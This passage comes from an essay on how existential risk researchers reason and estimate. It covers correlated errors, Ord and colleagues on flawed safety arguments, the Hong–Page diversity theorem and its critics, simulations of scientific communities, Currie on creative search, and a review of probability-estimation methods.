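A single analyst who was just as accurate, but whose errors were unrelated to theirs, would raise it to 2.9. Even if her squared errors were typically ten times as large as theirs, she would add 0.1, about twice as much as the twenty extra colleagues. So an unfamiliar method can be worth adding even when it is clearly less accurate than the established one.

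These gains depend on giving her estimate the right weight. In a plain average, hers is one of twenty-one estimates, so the equally accurate outsider raises the effective number only to about 2.1. A field that hires one anthropologist and keeps deciding by majority would get little of the benefit. But people need to know how accurate she is to choose the right weight, and a group that trusts a bad outsider too much ends up with something like the 40.

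Nobody can measure *r* for extinction, because nobody has observed the errors. Researchers can only guess it from what people have in common. Twenty people who all start from Ord's one in six and adjust it a little presumably have highly correlated errors, even if they come from different countries. But studies in which many teams analyse the same dataset have found that analysts with the same training can disagree a good deal, so shared methods don't make *r* equal to 1.

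### When the argument itself is wrong

The field had a version of this argument long before its critics organised. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, were all working at the Future of Humanity Institute when they asked what to make of a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They answered that the figure is only the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is:

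P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has only a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is still only one in a thousand. The first term is then about one in a billion, and the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

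The true rate of serious flaws may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and not every serious flaw leads to a retraction. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in roughly 11% of the statistical results, though these were mostly rounding and copying errors. Physicists may well be more careful.

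But physicists make mistakes too. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened on Long Island, some people feared that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. A 1999 analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, and if each had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety case, which had treated the Earth's survival as evidence. Even if such disasters were common, anyone able to look at the evidence would be on a planet that had survived. Their corrected estimate was lower than the original, at less than one in a trillion per year, so finding a flaw in a safety argument doesn't mean that the danger was real.

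A second argument can greatly reduce the risk if its flaws are independent of the first's. Suppose each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and either one, if sound, limits the risk to one in a billion. If the flaws are independent, both arguments fail only one time in a million, and the total risk falls about five-hundredfold, from one in a million to about two in a billion. If instead half of the flaws in the first argument would also invalidate the second, the total risk only halves, to about one in two million.

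How to get independent flaws depends on what might be wrong. Ord and colleagues separate an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations:

- **Calculations.** NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. A second team using exactly the same method could have caught this.
- **Models.** In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the reactions of one form of lithium. A second team checking the arithmetic would have confirmed the wrong answer. They needed someone with a different model.
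- **Theories.** Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat, so any calculation of the same kind would have gone wrong in the same way. Evidence that didn't depend on heat at all, such as the rate at which sediment builds up, could at least raise doubts.

A shared toolkit is therefore very good at removing errors in calculation, since colleagues can repeat one another's work, but much worse at removing errors in a theory that they all accept. The safety report for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva uses three arguments that are partly independent. The report argues that any black holes the machine made would quickly evaporate; that if they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge; and that if they were both stable and neutral, either they would grow too slowly to matter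 or others like them would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument covers the case where the previous one is wrong, but all three come from physicists.

The method's weak point is that it requires an estimate of the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues concede that hardly anyone knows what value to give this chance, and the result depends heavily on it. If it is one in a thousand, the report's estimate of one in a billion rises to one in a million, but if it is one in a million, the estimate rises only to two in a billion. They calculated that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Geneva collider, and the safety report had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume that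 without an argument. A critic could reply that it is just as bold to assume anything higher. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a blog post about a broader family of arguments, argues that strong and implausible claims need extensive evidence, and that assigning them a non-negligible probability doesn't provide it.

That objection seems right, because the formula can't show that a collider is dangerous, but the formula does show that nobody should put the risk as low as one in a billion on the strength of one argument. Ord and colleagues also allow for error in their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and the report's figure should stand, the remaining 10% leaves a risk of about one in ten million, a hundred times that figure.

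The correction is largest for reassuring claims. If there is an even chance that the reasoning behind Ord's estimate of one in six is unsound, and the risk would be 1% in that case, the corrected estimate is about one in 11. The same doubt about an estimate of one in a billion would multiply it by millions. So the field has most to gain from applying a second method to hazards that researchers have judged negligible using the first. These include most natural hazards and, for some authors, climate change.

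### What Hong and Page proved

Cremer and Kemp instead cite two papers by Hong and Page to support their claim that a diverse group will be more accurate than a less diverse one even if its members are individually less accurate. The better-known paper, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), is about finding solutions. In a search, the group keeps only the best answer anyone has found, so a bad suggestion does little harm, whereas a bad estimate still affects an average.

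The theorem concerns "problem solvers", each of whom takes a possible answer and either improves it or leaves it alone. It has these conditions, several of which Romaniega had to draw out of the original:

- Everyone ranks the possible answers in the same way, no two answers tie, and one is best.
- A solver never makes an answer worse, and gains nothing by trying twice.
- No solver reaches the best answer from every starting point.
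- Whenever the group has an answer short of the best, at least one solver in the pool can improve it.
- One solver has the highest average score.
- Solvers take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until they are all stuck.
- The pool contains unlimited identical copies of every solver.

Under these conditions, with probability one, there are sizes *N*₁ and *N* for which a group of *N*₁ randomly drawn solvers does better together than a group of the *N*₁ individually best solvers from a random pool of *N*.

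In an example from Romaniega, the four possible answers have values of 25, 50, 75 and 100, and the table gives the value each solver reaches from each starting point.

| Starting value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| 75 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Solver 1 is the best individual, averaging 75 against 68.75 for each of the others. But starting from 25, she gets to 50 and stops, and a hundred copies of her would stop there too. If Solver 2 joins her, he takes the answer from 50 to 75 and she takes it from there to 100. Together they find the best answer from every starting point. Solvers 2 and 3 working together average 81.25, which is better than any number of copies of Solver 1.

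Solver 3, however, adds nothing to Solver 1, because she can already do everything he can. He and Solver 2 have the same individual score, and both differ from her, so ranking them by score or checking whether they differ from her wouldn't show which one she needs.

### Thompson's objection and the replies

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argued that the theorem is little more than a restatement of its assumptions. The conditions guarantee that everyone working together always finds the best answer and that no one working alone always does, so the whole group must beat any one member. She used a die to illustrate the role of copies of the same solver. Each face stands for one of six solvers, with Solver 1 the best. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce a group that includes all six, while the best fifty of 10,000 throws will almost certainly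 all be Solver 1. The first group wins because fifty copies of one solver do no better than that solver alone. An employer can't hire copies of the same applicant, so the result doesn't help her decide whom to hire, although Page had recommended the theorem to people choosing 200 employees from a pool of thousands.

Thompson also found that the theorem failed as Hong and Page had stated it, because they had forgotten to rule out ties, an omission that is easy to repair. Her more interesting criticism is of the computer simulation in the same paper, which uses a ring of 2,000 points with random heights. Each solver has three step lengths, which it tries in turn, moving if the new point is higher and stopping when none of the steps helps. Hong and Page found that ten random solvers did better as a group than the ten best. Thompson reproduced this, but the groups she made as diverse as possible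 by Hong and Page's own measure did worse than the median random group. She concluded that the benefit came from randomness, which computer scientists had long known could improve a search.

Kuehn (2017) replied in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* that her mathematical criticisms were incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to whether the theorem is valid, and that she didn't appreciate how social scientists use mathematics. But he found her discussion of randomness valuable. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defended the original interpretation and asked for clearer ways to measure diversity.

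Singer's request is reasonable because the measure Thompson borrowed is odd. It compares two solvers position by position, so it counts a solver with steps of 1, 2 and 3 as completely different from one with steps of 3, 1 and 2, even though they use the same steps. A group can score highly on this measure and still have few distinct steps among its members. This explains how Thompson's most "diverse" groups could do badly even if diversity is useful. Measuring a research centre's diversity by counting the departments its staff came from could mislead in the same way.

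Thompson seems right about the theorem, which depends on copies that no real group contains. But the criticism seems wrong about the simulation, which doesn't depend on such copies and in which the random groups still do better.

### When the best performers are experts

*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) repeated the simulation with 1,320 possible solvers and 1,000 different rings. Nine random solvers reached an average height of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for the nine best. The random group scored higher 97.6% of the time, but only by about 2%.

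On one ring, all nine of the best solvers had steps of 4 and 12, but on the next two rings, none of the best nine had either step. Because the heights are completely random, a solver who does well on one ring will probably do no better than anyone else on the next. Grim and colleagues say these winners are better described as the luckiest than as experts, since an expert in judging cars' fuel efficiency should also be able to judge next year's models.

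To allow for real expertise, they smoothed the rings so that neighbouring points had similar heights. Some solvers then did well on one ring after another, and groups of these experts typically beat more diverse groups. Changing how the group works together or how many methods are available can reverse the result again. Holman, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity and Democracy*, likewise found that the diverse group loses its advantage to real experts but can regain it under different rules of deliberation. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, accept that diversity may sometimes beat ability but think Hong and Page's models provide no reliable evidence of when it does.

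Grim and colleagues also criticise a use of the result that closely resembles Cremer and Kemp's. Nunn, a writer on medicine, cited Hong and Page to argue that doctors should move away from evidence-based medicine towards a plurality of medical models. The simulation can't support that argument, because everyone in it can see which answer scores higher, whereas in medicine clinical trials are one of the main ways to find out which treatment works better.

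### Which of these conditions existential risk meets

Existential risk researchers don't all rank outcomes in the same way. Bostrom would count a billion sustainable years on Earth without major technological progress as a catastrophe, while many of his critics would be delighted. If two people who disagreed like this took turns improving a plan for humanity, each might undo the other's changes, and they would never reach a plan that satisfied both. Diversity of values can still be useful. In the model in *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity*, scientists with different standards sometimes reach more satisfying results than scientists who share one. But that model is different from Hong and Page's, whose theorem doesn't cover diversity of values.

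The theorem's condition that someone in the group can always improve a flawed answer may also fail. If everyone in the field has the same blind spot, the group gets stuck where its best member does. Cremer and Kemp argue that the field has excluded people who could improve on its answers.

Expertise is harder to judge. Grim and colleagues' definition requires experts to have a record of success on similar problems, and nobody has one for extinction. Astronomers do have one for asteroid orbits, and virologists for some aspects of epidemics. A panel estimating whether a particular asteroid will hit the Earth should probably consist of the best astronomers available, with at most a second team using different software. Nobody has a comparable record on whether survivors of a global collapse would rebuild. This weakens the case for deferring to a few people on that question, but it doesn't make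 other people's guesses more accurate.

The biggest difference is in feedback. In the simulation, a solver who moves to a new point knows immediately whether it is higher. A researcher who changes a colleague's estimate of extinction risk from 1% to 5% can't know whether she has improved it, and neither can the next person. After a varied group has passed the estimate around, it may therefore reflect only the last person's view.

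Cremer and Kemp would have done better to cite the error identity for estimates like this. Page himself treats problem solving and prediction as separate tasks in *Making the Difference* (2007), and attributes the gains in problem solving to the way people's tools combine. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, earlier research found that diversity matters more than individual ability when groups estimate a quantity, but that ability tends to matter more for difficult technical problems. These findings are more encouraging for a varied panel of forecasters than for a varied team designing a vaccine. Members of real groups also have to get along, unlike simulated solvers, and *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* reports that empirical studies have found both good and bad effects of diversity.

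Some tasks in existential risk research resemble Hong and Page's search. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, concedes that the theorem doesn't literally apply to realistic cases but thinks its "baton-passing" mechanism, in which one person carries on from where another got stuck, works more widely. The mechanism needs people who can recognise an improvement when they see one, as they often can when the task is to find a flaw in a safety argument or a route to disaster that everyone has missed. Physicists had overlooked the gap in the collider argument for years, but they could follow Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning once they saw it. Similarly, once a specialist in war asks what a nuclear war would do to a sunlight-reflecting programme, a climate modeller who had never considered the question can calculate how fast the hidden warming would return.

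## Whether unprecedented risks call for a wider search

Someone has to think of a possible route to disaster before colleagues can check it. In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, Currie, then at the Cambridge centre, argues that the way science rewards researchers discourages them from searching widely enough for such ideas. He wants a "well-adapted" science of existential risk, meaning one whose incentives suit the problem. He points out that scientists will adapt to whatever incentives they have, so someone needs to check that those incentives lead to the knowledge people want.

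### Hot and cold searches

Currie distinguishes two ways of looking for an answer. In a "cold" search, someone works through the possibilities close to what she already expects. In a "hot" search, she jumps to distant ones, much as a hot molecule moves more erratically than a cold one. Most people asked for the next number after 1, 3, 5 and 7 will say 9. But the numbers could be the odd primes with a 1 in front, which would make the next one 11, or the decimal digits of 359/2645, which would make it 2. A cold searcher tries 9 and then the answers that other simple patterns give, while a hot searcher is more likely to try 2 early on.

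Distance here depends on the searcher's own expectations. A person is more creative in Currie's sense the more likely she is to try something she considers improbable. Currie doesn't think hot searches are always better. He cites experiments by the psychologist Alison Gopnik and colleagues, in which young children were usually less efficient than adults at solving problems but did better when the solution followed an unusual pattern.

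By the same account, a group is creative if its members are likely to cover a wide range of solutions between them. They can do this even if each of them is cautious. Suppose five researchers study how a society might collapse, and each tries only small variations on her last idea. They will still cover a wide range if one starts from crop failure and the others from banking, satellites, epidemics and civil war. Five bold researchers who keep no records might cover less, because they could all try the same new idea without knowing it. So a field could search more widely by recruiting people with different starting points, without asking anyone to be reckless.

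A wider search doesn't guarantee a better answer. For over a century, palaeontologists divided dinosaurs into bird-hipped and lizard-hipped groups and placed each new fossil in one or the other. In 2017 Baron and colleagues reanalysed the fossils and drew the first branch of the family tree differently. Their critics recovered the traditional tree, but with very weak statistical support. Currie doesn't claim that the new tree is right, but he counts the episode as a gain in creativity because palaeontologists can now pursue hypotheses that the old division ruled out.

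### Why scientists might play safe

Currie's evidence that science rewards cold searches comes partly from the philosopher Kyle Stanford, who compared modern science with science before the mid-nineteenth century. Professional scientists need their peers' approval to keep working. Since the Second World War, they have also depended on peer-reviewed grants, which usually require them to state in advance what they expect to achieve. The head of a large laboratory who pursues a strange idea also risks the careers of her junior staff. Competition for jobs adds to the pressure. Currie quotes a 2017 editorial in *Nature* which estimated that three or four in every hundred British PhD students will get a permanent university post.

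He also mentions what Huw Price, a founder of the Cambridge centre, calls "reputation traps", in which a respected scientist can lose her standing just by giving a disreputable idea a fair hearing. Warning that a colleague's technology could kill everyone carries a similar risk, since a line of research that starts to look illegitimate may lose funding and new recruits.

This is a plausible account of science in general, though Currie calls his list of causes speculative and incomplete. It fits existential risk research less well. Bostrom meant his Oxford institute to escape such pressures, and a philosopher who wrote about human extinction in 2002 was exploring a distant idea by most academics' standards. But because distance depends on the searcher's expectations, research on the same topic can become a cold search within a generation. For someone who joined a longtermist centre in 2020,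 another threat model of advanced AI was one of the nearest ideas. The field also depends on a few donors, and centralised funding is on Currie's list of things that make scientists cautious.

### What is different about existential risks

Currie argues that existential risks call for a wider search because of several features that typical ones share. Human-made risks are unprecedented, so researchers have no past cases to build a model from, whereas asteroids and volcanoes leave traces in rock. He also calls the systems involved "wild", meaning that their parts affect one another and outside shocks keep disturbing them. He says an extreme solar flare would kill the roughly half a million people in the air at any moment, disable every satellite and temporarily strip away the ozone layer. To work out what would then happen to trade, health and politics, researchers would need to know how each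 system behaves when the others fail.

Researchers also don't know which hazards they have missed, or even which disciplines will be relevant. This uncertainty is probably Currie's best reason for a hot search. Staying close to a familiar idea is safer only if that idea is good. If nobody knows which ideas are good, a distant guess may be no riskier than a nearby one.

The remaining feature, public attention, seems to count against a wider search. Currie worries that the public or policymakers might act rashly on an early mistake, or stop listening after several false alarms. Both dangers grow if researchers publish more ideas that are unlikely to be right, so a field that rewards hot searches would have to be careful about which results it announces.

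Currie takes sciences such as palaeontology and archaeology as models for a better-adapted field. He calls their practitioners "methodological omnivores". They build tools for particular problems, use any evidence they can get, and tell speculative stories to help them decide where to look next. But palaeontologists can dig up a bone that contradicts their story. Researchers speculating about an engineered pandemic have analogies and laboratory results, but no remains of an earlier extinction with the same cause.

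### When sharing results makes a group less reliable

Currie draws on computer simulations of scientific communities to support the claim that cautious people can form an adventurous group. In one of the best known, the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) uses the example of doctors choosing between two drugs. The doctors know that the old drug works 50% of the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but they know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each doctor starts with a random credence that the new drug is better. In every round, she gives 1,000 patients whichever drug she prefers, then uses Bayes's rule to update her credence on her own results and those of the colleagues in her network.

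Only patients on the new drug provide information, because everyone already knows how well the old one works. If all the doctors go back to the old drug, they stop learning and stay wrong permanently. This can easily happen. Suppose a doctor has a credence of 52% that the new drug is better, and it works for 485 of her 1,000 patients. Her credence falls to 49%, and she abandons the new drug even though it is better. She will get a result at least that bad about one time in six.

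If every doctor sees every result, one unlucky batch can put all the doubtful ones off the new drug at once. If the doctors form a ring and each hears only from her two neighbours, some never see the bad batch and keep using the drug, and their results can later persuade the others to return to it. Zollman compared rings, wheels and fully connected networks of three to ten agents, and every possible network of six. Groups with more connections reached agreement faster but were less likely to agree on the better option. In a later version of the model, stubborn starting beliefs protected the group in much the same way as isolation. But when agents were both isolated and stubborn, they never agreed, so variety helps a group only if the variety eventually ends.

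Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulation under many more conditions, at least 10,000 times for each, and found that isolation helped noticeably only when learning was hard, because there were few researchers, small batches of data or two options that were nearly as good as each other. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients each, raising the new drug's success rate from 50.1% to 51% cut the ring's advantage to less than two percentage points, and at 52.5% the advantage vanished. Larger groups also gained little from isolation. At 50.1%, a fully connected group of 100 doctors found the better drug 99.12% of the time, compared with 100% for the ring, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average instead of 20.

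Existential risk research has few researchers and very little data, so this correction weakens Currie's argument less than it would in, say, cancer research. But Rosenstock and colleagues doubt that anyone can tell which real communities fall within the narrow range where isolation helps. They also describe a related model whose agents sometimes try the option they think is worse. If they do this often enough, full communication becomes the better arrangement. A funder who succeeded in making individual researchers more adventurous would therefore have less reason to keep them apart, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use both of Currie's routes to a wide search at once.

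### Followers and mavericks

Zollman's agents have only two options, while the simulation in Weisberg and Muldoon's *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009) has 10,201. Each option is a square on a grid and represents one approach to a research topic. An approach combines a question, a way of collecting data, a way of analysing it and a background theory. The height of the square represents how significant the resulting discovery would be. Most of the grid is flat, with two hills. Researchers start on the flat part and see only what is near them.

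Weisberg and Muldoon compared three rules for moving around:

- **Controls** ignore everyone else. They keep going while the ground rises, and step back and try a random direction when it falls.
- **Followers** look at the eight squares around them and prefer higher ones that somebody has already visited.
- **Mavericks** try to avoid approaches that others have already taken.

Ten controls found the tops of both hills in 95 of 100 runs, although some runs took tens of thousands of steps. Ten followers never found both, and even 200 followers did so in only 12% of runs. Many followers got stuck behind one another halfway up a hill or went round in circles on the flat, following their own trails. A community of 400 followers soon stopped moving, after visiting an average of 17% of the significant squares. The same number of controls visited 24% within 500 steps and 69% within 10,000. Mavericks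 did far better than either group, and adding some mavericks to a population of followers made the followers more productive too. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that a mixture of the two would be ideal in many fields.

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) dispute this in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*. They argue that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best strategy and that Weisberg and Muldoon's conclusion about dividing the work resulted from errors. When they generalised the model, they found reason to doubt that researchers gain from learning from one another in complex environments. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reproduces the original results in a different programming language but shows that small changes to the agents' rules can make a large difference.

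The original model has the odd implication that a community would do best if everyone were a maverick. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, attributes this to implausible modelling choices. In her own model, a community benefits, with one restriction, when some people explore and others follow up what they find. Her result seems a better guide for existential risk research, because if everyone in a small field looked for new hazards, nobody would stay with one long enough to find out whether it was dangerous.

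The difficulty of the problem matters here, as it did with the doctors. Pöyhönen's *Value of cognitive diversity in science* (2016) extended the landscape model and found that variety and learning from others helped only when the problem was hard enough. Huang's *Landscapes and Bandits* combined the two kinds of model and found that demographic diversity helped most in groups whose members were otherwise alike in how they worked. If this also holds outside the models, recruiting from a wider population would help most in fields where researchers use similar methods, and less in fields that have already varied their methods.

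### A mixed strategy as insurance

In a third kind of simulation, agents look for a true theory instead of a better drug or a more significant discovery. Devezer, Nardin and colleagues (2018), in *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, gave simulated scientists 14 statistical models, one of which had generated the data. At each step, one scientist proposes a model and tests it against the current consensus with new data. The winner becomes the new consensus. There are four types of scientist:

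- Theory testers propose small changes to the consensus.
- Boundary testers add interactions between factors, to see under what conditions the consensus holds.
- Mavericks pick any of the 14 models at random.
- Replicators repeat the previous experiment with new data.

Populations made up almost entirely of mavericks found the true model fastest. Those with almost all boundary testers took about 1,600 steps on average to find it and spent little time on it afterwards, yet nearly all their experiments replicated. This happened because they kept comparing wrong models that were very different from each other, so the same wrong model kept winning. Teams of existential risk researchers who check one another's estimates with the same threat model can also keep confirming a wrong result.

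In Devezer and colleagues' results, an even mixture of types did better than the worst single-type population on every measure, and its results varied little. This is weaker than their conclusion that an even mixture "optimizes" discovery, because the mixture wasn't always the best. In a version without replicators, using one common criterion for choosing between models, the mixed population held the true model 36% of the time. Theory testers held it 47% of the time, mavericks 41% and boundary testers 25%, so someone who knew that boundary testing was the weak strategy would leave it out.

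Devezer and colleagues aptly compare diversity to an investment portfolio, since they found that a mixture of strategies does worse than the best strategy but protects against the worst. Existential risk researchers have no record from which to identify their worst strategy, so this protection probably matters more to them than to most scientists. Pluralists argue for hedging on the same grounds.

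### Searching without feedback

The agents in all these simulations, like the solvers in Hong and Page's, find out how well they did. The doctors count the patients who recover. Researchers on the landscape learn the true significance of every approach they visit and face no penalty for visiting it. Devezer and colleagues' scientists get fresh data from the true model at every step, and that model is always among those they can propose.

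If Zollman's doctors had no patients, nobody's credence would change, and it wouldn't matter who talked to whom, because the doctors share results and not opinions. The group would keep its original variety and learn nothing from it. People estimating the probability of a kind of extinction that has never happened are in roughly this position. Unlike the doctors, though, they do share opinions, so a few respected people could bring everyone to the same number without any evidence. Isolation would help prevent this, but it couldn't help the group discover which number was right.

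Researchers do get feedback on some questions in the field. They can measure how much soot a burning building produces, for example, and test vaccines in trials. The drug model might fit questions like these if data are scarce, but keeping researchers apart only slows them down when data are plentiful.

The landscape model does suit the search for hazards and pathways that nobody has considered. Currie points out that a community may sometimes care more about exploring as much of the landscape as possible than about reaching the highest point. People can tell whether anyone has studied how a solar flare would affect the grain trade, even if they can't tell how likely that effect is to end in extinction. So in this search, it makes sense to reward people for studying what others haven't, even without feedback about the final outcome.

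Even then, someone has to decide which of the new pathways deserve more work. Weisberg and Muldoon assume that everyone in the community makes nearly the same judgements about significance. Existential risk researchers don't, so an idea that one considers significant may seem unimportant to another. Exploring each idea also takes time. If twenty researchers each spend a year on a distant idea and then move to another, the field could have a hundred sketches after five years but nothing that a government could use.

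### New hypotheses and new evidence

Too much adventure can also harm a science. The physicist Carlo Rovelli has complained that many of his colleagues take up theories in a spirit of "why not?", because nobody has refuted them and past revolutions in physics surprised everyone. He thinks this attitude has wasted much effort. In his view, physics has advanced through new data, or through taking successful theories very seriously and working out where they conflict. Schneider (2020), in *Creativity in the social epistemology of science*, argues that Rovelli's remarks make Currie's account harder to apply. He concludes that philosophers don't yet understand well how creativity and conservatism relate to the health of a science.

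If Rovelli is right, theoretical physicists make long leaps and their field is worse off for it, although by Currie's definition the field should count as creative. Currie can answer that he recommends hot searches only where the situation demands them. But parts of fundamental physics, like existential risk research, have very little direct evidence, and Currie gives scarce evidence as one reason to search widely. Scarce evidence also allows bad ideas to survive. He concedes that his definition does not obviously separate a creative search from a chaotic one.

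Currie's later paper, *Science & Speculation* (2021), offers a way to separate them by judging a speculation on what it does for an inquiry as well as on the evidence for it. A speculation may lead to a better-supported hypothesis, open up a new area or connect things that people already know. Currie had earlier called speculation idle when it can't direct further research, for instance by suggesting evidence that would favour one scenario over another. By this test, the story of a termination shock isn't idle, because climate modellers can work through it, but a story in which some unspecified invention kills everyone is idle until somebody says what to look for.

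Cremer and Kemp criticise the field both for drifting towards science fiction and for being too uniform. These criticisms are compatible if researchers make long leaps between hypotheses while using the same few kinds of evidence to assess them. Proposing a new threat model for a machine that nobody has built, for example, may be part of a hot search for hazards even if the search for methods stays cold. Currie mentions that his account can cover sources of evidence as well as solutions. Applying it to evidence would avoid much of Rovelli's complaint, because a new kind of evidence can rule ideas out as well as suggest them.

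Currie and Shahar Avin, another researcher at the Cambridge centre, use the term "method bias" for a preference for one kind of method even where it suits neither the available evidence nor the researchers' aims. In their simulations, this bias could make a community less efficient, but it could also help by preserving a variety of evidence. An archaeologist who insists on digging when a simulation would answer the question faster is wasting her time. But if everyone else has switched to simulations, she may be the only person who could notice that they all rest on a false assumption about how cities fail. The same is true of a forecaster who keeps asking for probabilities in a department of historians. Their stubbornness helps because they insist on different methods. If a funder requires everyone to use the same method, some people will still use it where it doesn't fit, and nobody will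 be collecting the evidence that could correct them.

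## How well probability forecasts work for existential risks

Numerical probability is probably the tool existential risk researchers share most widely. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, gathered 67 published claims about the probability of 13 kinds of hazard and examined the methods behind them. About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

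### Ten ways to get a number

Beard and colleagues sorted the methods into ten types and scored each on four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses the little evidence available. Uncertainty is how well it copes with everything people don't know, including their own biases. Accessibility is whether a small research group could use it, and utility is whether the results are credible and help people choose policies. An asterisk means they were less confident of the score.

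| Method | How it produces a probability | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Reasons from general premises, as in the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Projects from past events, or multiplies the chances of a few steps | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Works backwards from a failure to the combinations of causes | Medium | Low | Medium* | Medium* |
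| Bayesian networks | Does the same, but lets causes depend on one another | High/medium | High | Low | Medium* |
| Adapted large-scale models | Applies an existing climate, epidemic or asteroid model to extreme cases | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | Takes one person's judgement | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Averages many people's judgements | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |
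| Weighted surveys | Gives some people's judgements more weight | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Enhanced solicitation | Trains experts, or has them exchange reasons and revise | High/medium | Medium* | Low | Medium* |
| Prediction markets | Lets people bet on the outcome | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |

The result of a toy model can depend almost entirely on who chooses the numbers, even though the model looks objective. In the dispute over experiments that make flu viruses more transmissible, researchers estimated the chance of an accidental pandemic by multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that biosecurity then fails. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used this model, as did the virologist Ron Fouchier, but their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million. Martin Hellman, who estimated the risk of a nuclear war growing out of a crisis like the Cuban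 missile crisis, openly chose his evidence to avoid looking "alarmist".

A less obvious defect of surveys is that multiplying their medians can give a misleading result. Suppose three people estimate the chance that somebody builds a superintelligent machine, and then the chance that such a machine would kill everyone. The first answers 90% and 1%, the second 50% and 50%, and the third 10% and 90%. Both medians are 50%, and multiplying them gives a 25% chance of extinction. But the three people's individual answers imply extinction risks of 0.9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

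Prediction markets have trouble paying out on human extinction because nobody could collect on a correct "yes". The forecasting platform Metaculus therefore asks people to trade "in good faith" on its question about human extinction by 2100.

Beard and colleagues thought enhanced solicitation was the method the field neglected most. Its best-known version is the Delphi technique, developed by the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Experts answer a question, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again, and those with extreme answers have to justify them. David Manheim used related methods with specialists in infectious disease, many of whom at first rejected the idea that a natural disease could kill a billion people. He asked for a fundamental reason why it couldn't happen and had them think through what properties such a disease would need. Most then gave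 useful estimates that agreed reasonably well with one another. One still thought it impossible, but now explained that public health measures would always stop the disease in time, which is plainly better than an unexplained "never". However, Manheim's questions also pushed people toward higher estimates, and a study that pressed those who gave high estimates just as hard might have ended with lower ones.

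Beard and colleagues found no method that was best overall. They criticized researchers more sharply for repeating poor estimates when better ones existed. For example, researchers widely cite Robert Decker's 1990 estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt, although it is higher than most others and volcanologists often consider it pessimistic. Most methods also let authors explain their reasoning and state their uncertainty with little extra effort, but many authors don't. Beard and colleagues blamed concern for reputation, since admitting uncertainty makes authors seem less credible and explaining their reasoning gives critics something to attack.

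### Rigour against ease of use

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, replied later the same year and summarises his three points in the institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. The first is that an estimate has to cover severity as well as the triggering event. The chance that nuclear war ends civilisation is the chance of the war multiplied by the chance that the survivors then fail to hold civilisation together. Researchers can learn something about the chance of war from near misses and past crises, but they need quite different evidence about the survivors.

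Baum's second point is that the methods that score well on rigour, uncertainty and utility score badly on accessibility. A rough calculation supports him. If "very low" counts as 0, "low" as 1, "medium" as 2 and "high" as 3, a method can score up to 9 in total on the first three criteria. The three most accessible methods average 1.8, the three with medium accessibility average 4.3, the three with low accessibility average 5.8, and the least accessible one scores 9. Weighted surveys are the main exception, because they are harder to run than ordinary surveys and score slightly worse. Selection may explain part of the pattern, since people soon abandon methods that are both laborious and poor, so reviews don't include them.

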